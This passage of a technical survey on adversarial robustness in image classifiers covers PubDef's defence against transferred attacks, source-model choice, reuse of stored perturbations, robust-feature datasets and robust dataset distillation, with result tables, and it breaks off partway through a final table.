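Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) went further in *PUBDEF* and dropped the network's own perturbations. Their method, PubDef, defends against an attacker who computes a perturbation on a downloaded public model and hopes that it transfers to the target. This attacker doesn't know the target's weights, can't train a model and can't send the target many trial images. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that such attacks are the easiest to carry out and that other security measures can handle the rest.

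PubDef sorts public models into four groups by how they were trained: ordinarily, adversarially under the ℓ∞ norm, adversarially under the ℓ2 norm, or for robustness to common corruptions such as blur and noise. It takes one source model from each group, starting with the most robust model in each of the three robust groups and any model from the ordinary group. It then trains a classifier against these sources and tests it on attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces a stronger attack than the chosen source, that model replaces the source. CIFAR-10 needed no swaps, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet had only three sources because suitable ℓ2-trained models were hard to find.

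For each source, the trainer uses ten-step PGD to compute four perturbed versions of every training image, each from a different random starting point. In the simplest form of training, the trainer picks a source at random at each iteration and minimises the sum of the losses on the clean and perturbed images.

The test paired 24 public models with 11 attack methods, giving 264 combinations, and counted only the most successful attack. The comparison networks are the best adversarially trained networks of the same architecture on RobustBench.

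| Dataset | Undefended: clean | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: worst transferred attack | PubDef: clean | PubDef: worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.3% | 68.8% | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | 80.4% | 63.0% | 36.2% | 78.5% | 62.3% |

On ImageNet, PubDef was 62% accurate under the strongest transferred attack, compared with 36% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was only 2 points below that of an undefended network. A variant that gave more weight to the more damaging sources reached 63.0%.

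These gains depend on the attacker's limits. White-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the black-box Square Attack left PubDef with 8.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained network with 67.3%. Adding random noise to the input raised these figures to 79.8% and 78.9%, respectively. But the same noise raised an undefended network from 0.2% to 66.2%, so most of PubDef's improvement came from the noise. Randomness can also make an attack look weaker than it is. A determined attacker could also train a private source model.

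PubDef handles attacks it didn't train on, as long as they come from public models. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against the worst of the attacks used in training and 88.6% against the worst of all 264. The drop on ImageNet was larger, from 70.6% to 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space the budget allows, so a few examples cover most of that part. Within the ℓ∞-trained group, perturbations of the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, which is high for vectors with thousands of dimensions. In the ordinary group it was only 0.04, so the explanation is less convincing there.

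Such generalisation isn't guaranteed. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), PGD fooled a detector trained on PGD examples 0.01% of the time, but single-step FGSM fooled it 24.1% of the time. FGSM is normally the weaker attack, so the detector had probably learned to recognise traces that PGD leaves in an image.

Storing perturbations shortens training if the run is long enough. Let T be the time for one epoch of standard adversarial training. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that generating the perturbations takes 16T and each subsequent epoch takes 0.2T. The two methods then take the same time at 20 epochs, and a 50-epoch run takes 26T instead of 50T. Several networks can use the same perturbations, so ten 50-epoch runs would take 116T in total instead of 500T.

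For CIFAR-10, the stored set contains 16 perturbed copies of each image, or 800,000 in total. Keeping one version per source model instead of four reduces generation time and storage to a quarter. This lowered accuracy under the worst transferred attack by only 0.5 points.

### Choosing the source model

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*, measured how often a perturbation that fools one network also fools another, counting only images that both networks classified correctly without an attack. Between ordinarily trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed, 89.9% of PGD perturbations transferred at a budget of 8/255 (standard deviation 1.1 points). A ResNet-18 trained from a different seed is therefore only slightly worse as a source of perturbations. For VGG11, an older and simpler design, the rate was 58.6%. Transfer between different architectures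 was generally much weaker.

The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, can matter as much as the architecture. For a version of VGG11 with batch normalisation, 83.0% of perturbations transferred when both networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (standard deviation 1.1 points), but only 49.1% when both used Adam (standard deviation 2.3 points).

The choice of attack made an even larger difference. The basic Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and only 3.9% of its perturbations transferred between ResNet-18 networks. A perturbation that barely crosses one network's decision boundary will often fall short of another's. Stored training examples should therefore come from an attack that uses the whole perturbation budget, such as PGD.

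*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compared five source networks and found that deeper or more complex ones didn't always produce more transferable perturbations.

How the source model was trained matters more. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same ImageNet architectures. They computed attacks on four small networks of each type and tested the attacks on eight large networks of each type, using 2,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows the target networks' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

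| Source model | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Perturbations from adversarially trained sources were stronger against both types of target, and by 35 points against robust ones. This fits the results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where perturbations from an ordinary network barely affected its robust counterpart. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on similar, recognisable parts of objects, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while each ordinary network relies more on its own fine textures. A perturbation that disrupts the shared features would then work on many networks.

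The effect may differ in size under normal training conditions. The robust networks were trained with a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the test's budget. At 5/255, white-box PGD already left each with less than 13% accuracy. The test therefore measures how attacks transfer between mildly robust networks at a budget far beyond what they can withstand.

The source model also has to be truly robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw the opposite effect with single-step adversarial training. Attacks from an ordinary Inception v3 caused an error rate of 39.2% on Inception v4, but attacks from an adversarially trained Inception v3 caused only 31.1%. The adversarially trained model had uninformative gradients, so its perturbations were weak against other models too.

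How much a source model adds to training depends on which weaknesses the other sources already cover, so the source that produces the strongest attacks isn't necessarily the most useful to train against. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, ℓ∞-trained models generally produced the strongest attacks. But leaving the ℓ∞ source out of PubDef's CIFAR-10 training lowered accuracy under the worst transferred attack by only 8.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary source, 28.5 for the ℓ2 source and 31.7 for the corruption-robust source. Training against the ℓ2 source alone gave over 80% accuracy against attacks from the ℓ∞ group, whereas training against the ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group.

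PubDef's method of selecting sources also did much better than random selection. Sitawarin and colleagues trained 30 networks with four sources drawn at random, and 30 more with one random source from each group. Their average accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 62.9% and 77.3%, compared with 88.6% for the selected sources. Using 8, 12 or all 24 public models as sources raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount. Extra sources may even do harm. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* links the weaker results of two detectors to training on samples from too many sources and attacks.

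*The Power of Many* (2025) trains a separate network to generate perturbations against a classifier whose weights are reset to random values at the start of every epoch, rather than against a trained source model. The generator can't specialise in one set of weights, so it has to find patterns that work on many. The generator is then frozen and used as an ordinary image transformation.

### Fixed and fresh perturbations compared

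The results so far suggest that fixed perturbations protect against transferred attacks but not against white-box ones. Two studies from 2026 directly compare fixed perturbations with ones recomputed during training, but neither uses the deep image classifiers discussed above.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), the fixed training set consists of the clean data and ten PGD copies computed on a frozen, ordinarily trained model. Under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.1, a small neural network trained on this set had 34.1% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the same network trained with fresh perturbations. At a budget of 0.2, the accuracies were 13.2% and 75.6%. Without an attack, the network trained on the fixed set was about a point more accurate. The standard deviation was under half a point for fresh perturbations and is not reported for the fixed set, but a gap of more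 than 40 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

*Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) ran each method with three seeds. Fuzzy ARTMAP classifies an image by comparing it with stored categories, and it learns from each training example only once. The datasets contain small greyscale pictures of digits (USPS and MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and letters. The table shows accuracy on only the test images that the model classified correctly without an attack. Accuracy is averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and given with the standard deviation across seeds.

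| Dataset | Attack | No adversarial training | Fixed perturbations | Fresh perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | White-box | 21.7 ± 0.2% | 12.6 ± 0.4% | 25.9 ± 0.6% |
| USPS | Transferred | 48.4 ± 0.2% | 63.8 ± 0.8% | 57.3 ± 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | White-box | 24.4 ± 0.6% | 14.9 ± 0.2% | 34.0 ± 0.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Transferred | 79.8 ± 0.3% | 82.1 ± 0.1% | 79.9 ± 0.9% |
| MNIST | White-box | 61.5 ± 0.1% | 14.8 ± 0.2% | 51.2 ± 0.6% |
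| MNIST | Transferred | 92.1 ± 0.2% | 89.2 ± 0.3% | 88.2 ± 1.0% |

Training on fixed perturbations was worse than no adversarial training under white-box attack, but it was the best of the three methods under transferred attacks on USPS and Fashion-MNIST. Testing only transferred attacks would therefore have given the wrong ranking for white-box robustness. Training on fresh perturbations didn't always help either, lowering white-box accuracy on MNIST by 10 points.

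Cairns and colleagues removed the difference between fixed and fresh perturbations by training only on perturbed images that the current model misclassified. With this filter, white-box accuracy on MNIST was 53.6% with fixed perturbations and 53.0% with fresh ones, and fixed perturbations also did at least as well on the other three datasets. The filter lets the current model influence which examples it trains on, even though the examples themselves are fixed. It is not known whether the filter would help a deep network that sees the same images hundreds of times.

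### Reusing perturbations across epochs

A compromise is to store perturbations but keep updating them. The source model is then the same network at an earlier stage of training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested attacks from each of the three preceding epochs on the current network. The attacks kept most of their strength and transferred better than attacks from copies trained with other seeds.

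Standard PGD starts again near the clean image in every epoch and discards the perturbation from the previous one. ATTA, a method by Zheng and colleagues, starts from the perturbation stored in the previous epoch, takes one or more steps, trains on the result and stores the new perturbation, so the attack gets stronger from epoch to epoch. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs produced as high a loss as a standard 12-step attack.

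Training usually shifts and flips the images at random, so a stored perturbation no longer lines up with the image in the next epoch. ATTA therefore reverses the shift and flip before storing the perturbation. Without this correction, robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 42.6%, and training without any shifts or flips gave 41.6%. The weights also change quickly early in training, which makes old perturbations useless, so on CIFAR-10 ATTA discards them and starts again every ten epochs.

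The table shows results for a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy is measured with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Attack steps per iteration | Clean | Robust | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 93.2% | 22.3% | 435 |
| PGD | 10 | 87.5% | 47.1% | 2,027 |
| PGD with ATTA | 1 | 85.7% | 51.0% | 134 |
| PGD with ATTA | 10 | 83.8% | 54.3% | 690 |
| TRADES | 10 | 84.1% | 56.6% | 2,028 |
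| TRADES with ATTA | 1 | 85.0% | 54.5% | 199 |
| TRADES with ATTA | 10 | 83.7% | 57.3% | 752 |

Reusing perturbations raised robust accuracy from 22.3% to 51.0% with a single attack step, which is strong evidence that the stored perturbations help. The gain of about 7 points over ten-step PGD is less convincing, because ATTA trained for only 40 epochs while the baselines used the settings their developers recommended. When both used ten steps, ATTA took about a third of the time, so much of its speed must come from the shorter schedule. A shorter schedule also leaves less time for robust overfitting, which can lower the robust accuracy of plain PGD training by more than 7 points. ATTA's advantage over TRADES with ten steps is only 0.7 points.

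Other methods reuse perturbations over shorter periods. Free adversarial training, which Awad and colleagues used for their robust networks, repeats each batch several times and each time uses one gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) mentions a method that starts each attack from a previous batch's perturbation.

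*MemLoss* (Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2025) uses old adversarial examples as extra training data instead of as starting points. Mahdi and colleagues were concerned that a network forgets earlier attacks as it adapts to the latest ones. They saw this in a small two-dimensional problem, where the decision boundary after one epoch misclassified some of the adversarial examples from the epoch before. MemLoss adds a term to the TRADES loss for the examples from the last few epochs, and gives more weight to those the network now misclassifies. Mahdi and colleagues report higher clean accuracy than existing methods on CIFAR-10 and other datasets, with strong robustness. The old examples don't have to be generated again, but the network still has to process all of them in each epoch.

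## Making datasets that give robustness under ordinary training

Storing perturbations reduces the computation needed for attacks, while a robust dataset is meant to give some white-box robustness without any attacks during training. The idea comes from a theory about what classifiers learn from images.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

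Their definitions are for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if

the average over (x, y) of y · f(x)

is above zero, so that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if

the average over (x, y) of [ the minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

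is also above zero. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but under attack its average falls below zero and it points to the wrong class.

*Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simplified case that shows how such features can dominate. One input equals the label, which is 1 or −1, 97% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Another 1,600 noisy inputs each have a mean of 0.1 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each noisy input is nearly useless alone, but their sum has a mean of 160 times the label and a standard deviation of only 40, so its sign almost always matches the label. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every noisy input's mean to −0.1 times the label, which makes the sign of the sum almost always wrong. The same attack can only move the first input from ±1 to ±0.8, which does not change its sign.

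Wu and colleagues prove that the best ordinarily trained linear classifier for this problem has clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 0.2%. They also prove that a robust dataset exists. It keeps the strong input and replaces the noisy ones with a constant, so the classifier can learn only from the strong input. Ordinary training then gives 97% accuracy with or without the attack. Nobody can list the non-robust features in photographs and delete them, so anyone building a robust dataset of photographs has to find them indirectly.

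### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features by building a training set in which little else matched the labels. They gave each CIFAR-10 image a new label at random, then perturbed the image with 100 PGD steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 predict that label. To a person, the perturbed images look unchanged and most of the labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on these images and labels classified 63.3% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

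With random labels, the perturbations might also have added a little robust information about the new class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made a second set, giving every image of one class the label of the next class. Robust features in this set predict the wrong answer on the test images, so they can only lower accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and got 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with next-class labels.

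The perturbations have to come from an ordinary network. When Ilyas and colleagues computed them on an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the second set got only 5.8% accuracy on the test images. It had learned the shifted labels from the visible objects, and it got 65.5% when the test labels were shifted the same way.

These results also help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label set, made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set, as one would expect if the networks share non-robust features.

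Not every adversarial example contains such features. Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled one network but left the predictions of other networks trained in the same way unchanged. Training on these examples gave 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, which is about chance. They call these examples adversarial bugs because they exploit a flaw in one network's weights. The small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training returned 86% of the bugs to the correct label, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label after the same changes.

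### Extracting a robust dataset

An adversarially trained network should rely mostly on robust features, so Ilyas and colleagues used one as a filter. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its second-to-last layer gives an internal representation of each image, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the label scores.
2. Choose a training image as the target, for example a truck, and another training image at random as the starting point, for example a frog.
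3. Change the starting image until its representation is close to the target's. If g(x) is the representation of the target and x′ is the image being changed, the aim is to minimise ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂. This takes 1,000 gradient steps, each with an ℓ2 length of 0.1. Pixel values have to stay in the valid range, but there is no perturbation budget.
4. Store the changed image with the target's label, "truck".
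5. Do the same for every training image, then train a new network on the stored images without any attack.

The optimisation starts from a randomly chosen image so that features the robust network doesn't use won't predict the new label. It copies into that image the features the network uses to recognise a truck. The other features should stay as they were in the starting image, which was as likely to show a frog or a cat as a truck. This only works if the optimisation doesn't change those other features, which Ilyas and colleagues had no way to guarantee.

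The procedure takes a thousand gradient steps per image, about as much computation as 125 epochs of adversarial training with a seven-step attack.

Ilyas and colleagues also made a version by starting from random noise and taking 10,000 steps. As a control, they repeated the construction with an ordinary network as the filter. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
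|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control dataset started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The most informative comparison is with the control, which used the same procedure with a different network as the filter. It gave similar clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the robustness must have come from the choice of filter network. Ilyas and colleagues did not report the spread across runs, but the 47-point gap at the smaller budget is far too large to be due to chance.

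However, the new network kept only 58% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 31% at the larger one. At a budget of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 77.3% on the altered training images, 62.5% on test images altered in the same way and 48.3% on the original test images. About half of the 29-point drop therefore came from moving to new images and half from the difference between altered and normal photographs.

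AutoAttack didn't exist yet, so they tested the network with up to 2,500 PGD steps and with a different loss by Carlini and Wagner. Robust accuracy levelled off at about 48% under both.

### Replication under ℓ∞ attacks

Crawford and colleagues repeated the construction with a ResNet-50 trained adversarially at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They attacked each network with 100 steps of PGD aimed at a chosen wrong label.

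| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 78.8% | 61.6% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 9.3% | 2.0% |

Clean accuracy was within a percentage point of the original result, and the robust dataset again gave substantial robustness to small perturbations. But accuracy was close to zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This is consistent with the original figures, because that budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm more than three times the largest ℓ2 budget in the original test. The true robust accuracies may also be somewhat lower, since an attack that targets one wrong label can fail when a different label would have been easier to reach.

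The decline was slower on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. A ResNet-18 trained on a robust version of SVHN had 66.3% robust accuracy at 3/255 and 12.7% at 8/255. Adversarial training gave 63.2% at 8/255.

### The return of non-robust features

The gap may exist because a robust dataset removes non-robust features but doesn't protect against adversarial bugs. Crawford and colleagues tested this by scoring each successful attack. They trained four more networks with the same recipe but different seeds, measured how far the perturbation moved the four networks' average prediction, and divided this by the typical distance between the predictions for a clean image with the original label and one with the new label. A score near 1 means the perturbation moved the average prediction about as far as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network.

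At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the robust dataset scored below 0.1, compared with 36.6% of those on the adversarially trained network. Bugs therefore can't explain most of the gap. Most of the attacks manipulated features that all the networks trained on the robust dataset had learned, even though the dataset was supposed to exclude features that easy to manipulate.

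Crawford and colleagues then built a second-order robust dataset by repeating the extraction with the network trained on the first robust dataset as the filter. If that network relied on robust features, an image of a frog optimised to match a truck's representation should start to look like a truck, as it does with an adversarially trained filter. If it relied on non-robust features, the image should still look like a frog, because changes too small to see would be enough for a match. The images stayed close to their starting points, much like those from an ordinarily trained filter. Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features had returned during ordinary training.

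The comparison relied on looking at sample images. Training another network on the second-order dataset and attacking it would allow a numerical comparison. Still, the images are consistent with the transfer scores and the low robust accuracy at 8/255.

Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones. An adversarially trained network might recognise a truck by combining many weak patterns so that no small perturbation can change its prediction. An image optimised to match its representation then contains all of those patterns. A new network trained on such images can rely on just a few of them, and ordinary training doesn't penalise it for doing so. If this is right, the robustness lies partly in how the network combines the patterns, which a set of images can't fully specify.

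### Optimising the images through a kernel

Extraction never directly measures the robustness of the network that will learn from the images. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, made that robustness the objective:

minimise over the dataset D: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; D), y) ].

Here f(·; D) is the classifier that results from training on D. This is the min-max objective of adversarial training, except that the images change instead of the weights. It is a bilevel problem, because one optimisation contains another. Evaluating a candidate dataset requires training a classifier on it, and retraining after each small change to the images would take far too long.

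Tsilivis and colleagues avoided the retraining by using kernel regression, which predicts a label from an image's similarity to each training image. If X is the set of training images, Y their labels and K a table of similarities, the prediction for a new image x is

f(x) = K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · Y.

This formula gives the trained classifier in one step, so it is possible to compute directly how a change to any training image would alter a prediction. For the similarities they used the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an infinitely wide neural network learns. Their method, adv-KIP, starts from real images and repeats three steps:

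1. Draw a batch of other training images and perturb them with PGD against the current kernel classifier.
2. Compute the classifier's loss on the perturbed batch.
3. Change the images in the dataset, and optionally their labels, in the direction that lowers this loss.

The finished CIFAR-10 set had 40,000 images, 4,000 per class. The kernel classifier had 60.1% clean accuracy and 36.3% robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Tsilivis and colleagues then trained four kinds of neural network on the finished set. The table gives means and standard deviations over three seeds, and the last column gives results for adversarial training of the same network on the original images.

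| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer CNN | 72.1 ± 0.1% | 67.0 ± 0.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 26.2% |
| AlexNet | 68.9 ± 0.8% | 49.1 ± 0.6% | 0.9 ± 1.4% | 19.0% |
| VGG11 | 74.9 ± 0.5% | 53.2 ± 10.3% | 0.3 ± 0.2% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-20 | 81.5 ± 0.6% | 0.2 ± 0.2% | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 35.4% |

Under PGD, the small CNN seemed more than twice as robust as its adversarially trained counterpart, which had 31.5% accuracy, but under AutoAttack its accuracy fell to zero. On MNIST, accuracy was over 97% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3. The results were consistent over three seeds, but this did not expose the error because every run used the same inadequate attack.

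The cause was gradient masking. The networks became extremely confident on nearly every test image, so the cross-entropy gradient vanished around the images they classified correctly. The small CNN had 66.3% accuracy under the part of AutoAttack that uses cross-entropy, but 0.0% under the targeted attack with the DLR loss and 0.03% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The network has no random or non-differentiable parts, so the masking came from training alone.

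The timing fits this explanation. On the small CNN, accuracy under PGD began to rise only after about 250 epochs, when the training loss had already reached zero. By then, the network had little left to learn from the images, but it could still become more confident. Tsilivis and colleagues also chose each network's learning rate based on accuracy under FGSM and PGD, which would favour settings that produce masking.

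### Retesting the extracted dataset

The failure raised doubts about the earlier robust dataset, so Tsilivis and colleagues trained the same four networks on the CIFAR-10 images that Ilyas and colleagues released. The budgets of 64/255 and 128/255 are almost identical to the original 0.25 and 0.5.

| Network | Clean | PGD, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 128/255 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
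| Three-layer CNN | 65.3 ± 0.4% | 63.7 ± 0.4% | 0.5 ± 0.1% | 10.4 ± 0.6% |
| AlexNet | 57.1 ± 1.3% | 26.6 ± 4.8% | 0.6 ± 0.3% | 8.1 ± 1.8% |
| VGG11 | 68.4 ± 2.0% | 47.5 ± 6.1% | 6.9 ± 2.5% | 26.3 ± 3.0% |
| ResNet-20 | 72.4 ± 0.2% | 35.7 ± 3.0% | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 7.2 ± 1.4% |

All four scored far below the 48.2% and 21.9% robust accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured at these budgets with a ResNet-50. None exceeded 1.2% at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

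This evidence does not establish that the original result was entirely an illusion. Tsilivis and colleagues used other architectures and trained most of them for much longer, 2,000 epochs. Their clean accuracy was also 13 to 28 points lower than in the original experiment. The original network gave the same result under PGD and under the Carlini–Wagner loss, which would be unlikely if masking were as severe as in the small CNN. The replication by Crawford and colleagues also showed no severe masking at 8/255, since plain PGD reduced accuracy to 2.0%.

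Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the same released images and measured a robust accuracy of 14.6% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The four networks of Tsilivis and colleagues had between 0.05% and 4.7% in the same test. The images and the attack were the same, so the difference must come from the network and how it was trained. The same robust dataset can therefore give some real robustness to small perturbations under one training recipe and almost none under another.

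### A tri-level method

Wu and colleagues also optimised a dataset directly, but with a real network in place of the kernel. They describe the problem as having three levels: training a network on the robust dataset, attacking that network, and improving the dataset. Their algorithm starts with a copy of the original images and goes through them in small batches:

1. Update the network's weights with one ordinary gradient step on the current robust images. This single step stands in for a full training run.
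2. Perturb the matching original images with ten steps of PGD against the updated network.
3. Change each pixel value of the robust images by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the network's loss on the perturbed originals. The labels stay the same.

The robust images affect the loss in the last step only through the weight update in the first step. For example, in a linear classifier with the simplest loss, training on a stored cat image z adds γz to the weights, where γ is the learning rate. This raises the score of a perturbed cat image x′ by γ(z · x′), so the best way to improve z is to move it towards x′. The stored images gradually gain the features that would have trained the network to withstand the latest attacks.

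Wu and colleagues made a separate CIFAR-10 dataset for each budget, with 5,000 images per class. The table gives the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Training images | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ2 0.25 | ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.3% (93.2%) | 0.0% (93.2%) | 9.9% (93.2%) | 0.0% (93.2%) |
| Attacks on an ordinary network | 48.2% (84.7%) | 17.9% (80.5%) | 47.1% (81.8%) | 21.3% (81.1%) |
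| Extracted robust dataset | 36.4% (77.5%) | 14.6% (78.6%) | – | – |
| Tri-level method | 54.7% (87.2%) | 26.8% (85.6%) | 59.5% (86.6%) | 27.4% (85.1%) |

The ℓ2 results for the extracted dataset are the original PGD figures, not a rerun, so they aren't comparable with the AutoAttack results. The fairest baseline is the set of stored attacks on an ordinary network, which is much simpler to make. The tri-level method beat it by 6 to 12 points in robust accuracy and had higher clean accuracy.

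That advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. Over ten random seeds, robust accuracy at 2/255 was 54.4%, with a spread of 0.7 points. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, it was 52.5%, with a spread of 0.6 points. The clean accuracy listed beside the 2/255 result, 97.3%, is probably a misprint, since the main result is 87.2%.

Smaller sets also worked, though less well. With 500 images per class, a tenth of the original number, robust accuracy at 2/255 was 37.7% and clean accuracy was 83.3%. With 1,000, they were 43.9% and 86.1%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the full-sized set gave 25.4% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 60.0% clean accuracy, but the robust figure comes from a ten-step PGD attack instead of AutoAttack.

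Unlike the kernel method, this method gives robustness that holds under AutoAttack. But robust accuracy halved between perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and the main CIFAR-10 results don't go beyond 4/255, which is half the standard budget. For comparison, adversarial training of a larger network with generated images reached 88.4% robust accuracy at 2/255.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinarily trained classifier on the robust images instead of training one from scratch, so part of its clean accuracy may come from its earlier training on the original images. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a network trained only on the robust dataset would perform.

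Wu and colleagues report that a dataset made with a ResNet-18 also improved the robustness of a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-50. On MNIST, a dataset made with one set of initial weights worked for two others. These are mild tests, since all three ResNets belong to the same family. A larger change of network can matter much more. With adv-KIP, accuracy even under PGD ranged from 67.0% on the small CNN to 0.2% on the ResNet-20.

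Making a CIFAR-10 dataset took about two hours on one graphics card, and fine-tuning took at most ten minutes, while Wu and colleagues put adversarial training at more than a day on the same card. The method therefore saves time even for a single network, provided that robustness to very small perturbations is enough.

### Robust distilled datasets

Dataset distillation compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. A network trained on them is less accurate than one trained on all the data but takes far less time to train. Robust distillation is meant to give that network some robustness as well.

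Lai, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories*, make the synthetic images imitate the course of adversarial training. Their method, MAT, first trains a network adversarially on the full dataset at 4/255 and saves its weights after every epoch. It then loads the weights from some epoch t, trains them for N ordinary steps on the synthetic images, and compares the result with the weights saved M epochs after t. The loss is

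‖student's weights after N steps − saved weights at t + M‖² / ‖saved weights at t + M − saved weights at t‖².

Gradient descent adjusts the synthetic images to lower this loss. If the loss reached zero, a few steps of ordinary training on these images would have the same effect as M epochs of adversarial training.

Using the adversarial weights directly lowered robust accuracy from 5.6% to 4.8% with 10 images per class on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues found that weights change faster in adversarial training than in ordinary training, which makes them hard to imitate. When they saved a running average of the weights instead, robust accuracy rose to 11.9%. Averaging without adversarial training gave only 7.0%.

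Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, argue that robust distillation should concentrate on the images closest to being misclassified. An image's margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, and its robust margin is the smallest margin that an attacker can produce within the budget. Their method, C²R, estimates the robust margin with PGD and gives each image a priority of

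max(0, 1 − robust margin).

If a classifier gives an attacked image of a cat a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.6 for "dog", the image's robust margin is 0.4 and its priority is 0.6. An image with a robust margin of 3 has a priority of 0. C²R processes the images with the highest priority first. It combines the usual classification loss with a contrastive loss, which pulls together the internal representations of clean and attacked images of the same class and pushes apart those of different classes. With 10 images per class on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 24.8% with neither the ordering nor the contrastive loss, 26.7% with the ordering alone, 26.0% with the contrastive loss alone and 28.4% with both.

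The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for small convolutional networks. The two methods used different budgets, so their robust accuracies aren't comparable. Both sets of results are averages over five runs, but only Lai and colleagues give the spread.

| Method | Images per class | Clean | Robust, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAT, 4/255 | 1 | 36.0 ± 0.7% | 14.3 ± 0.6% |
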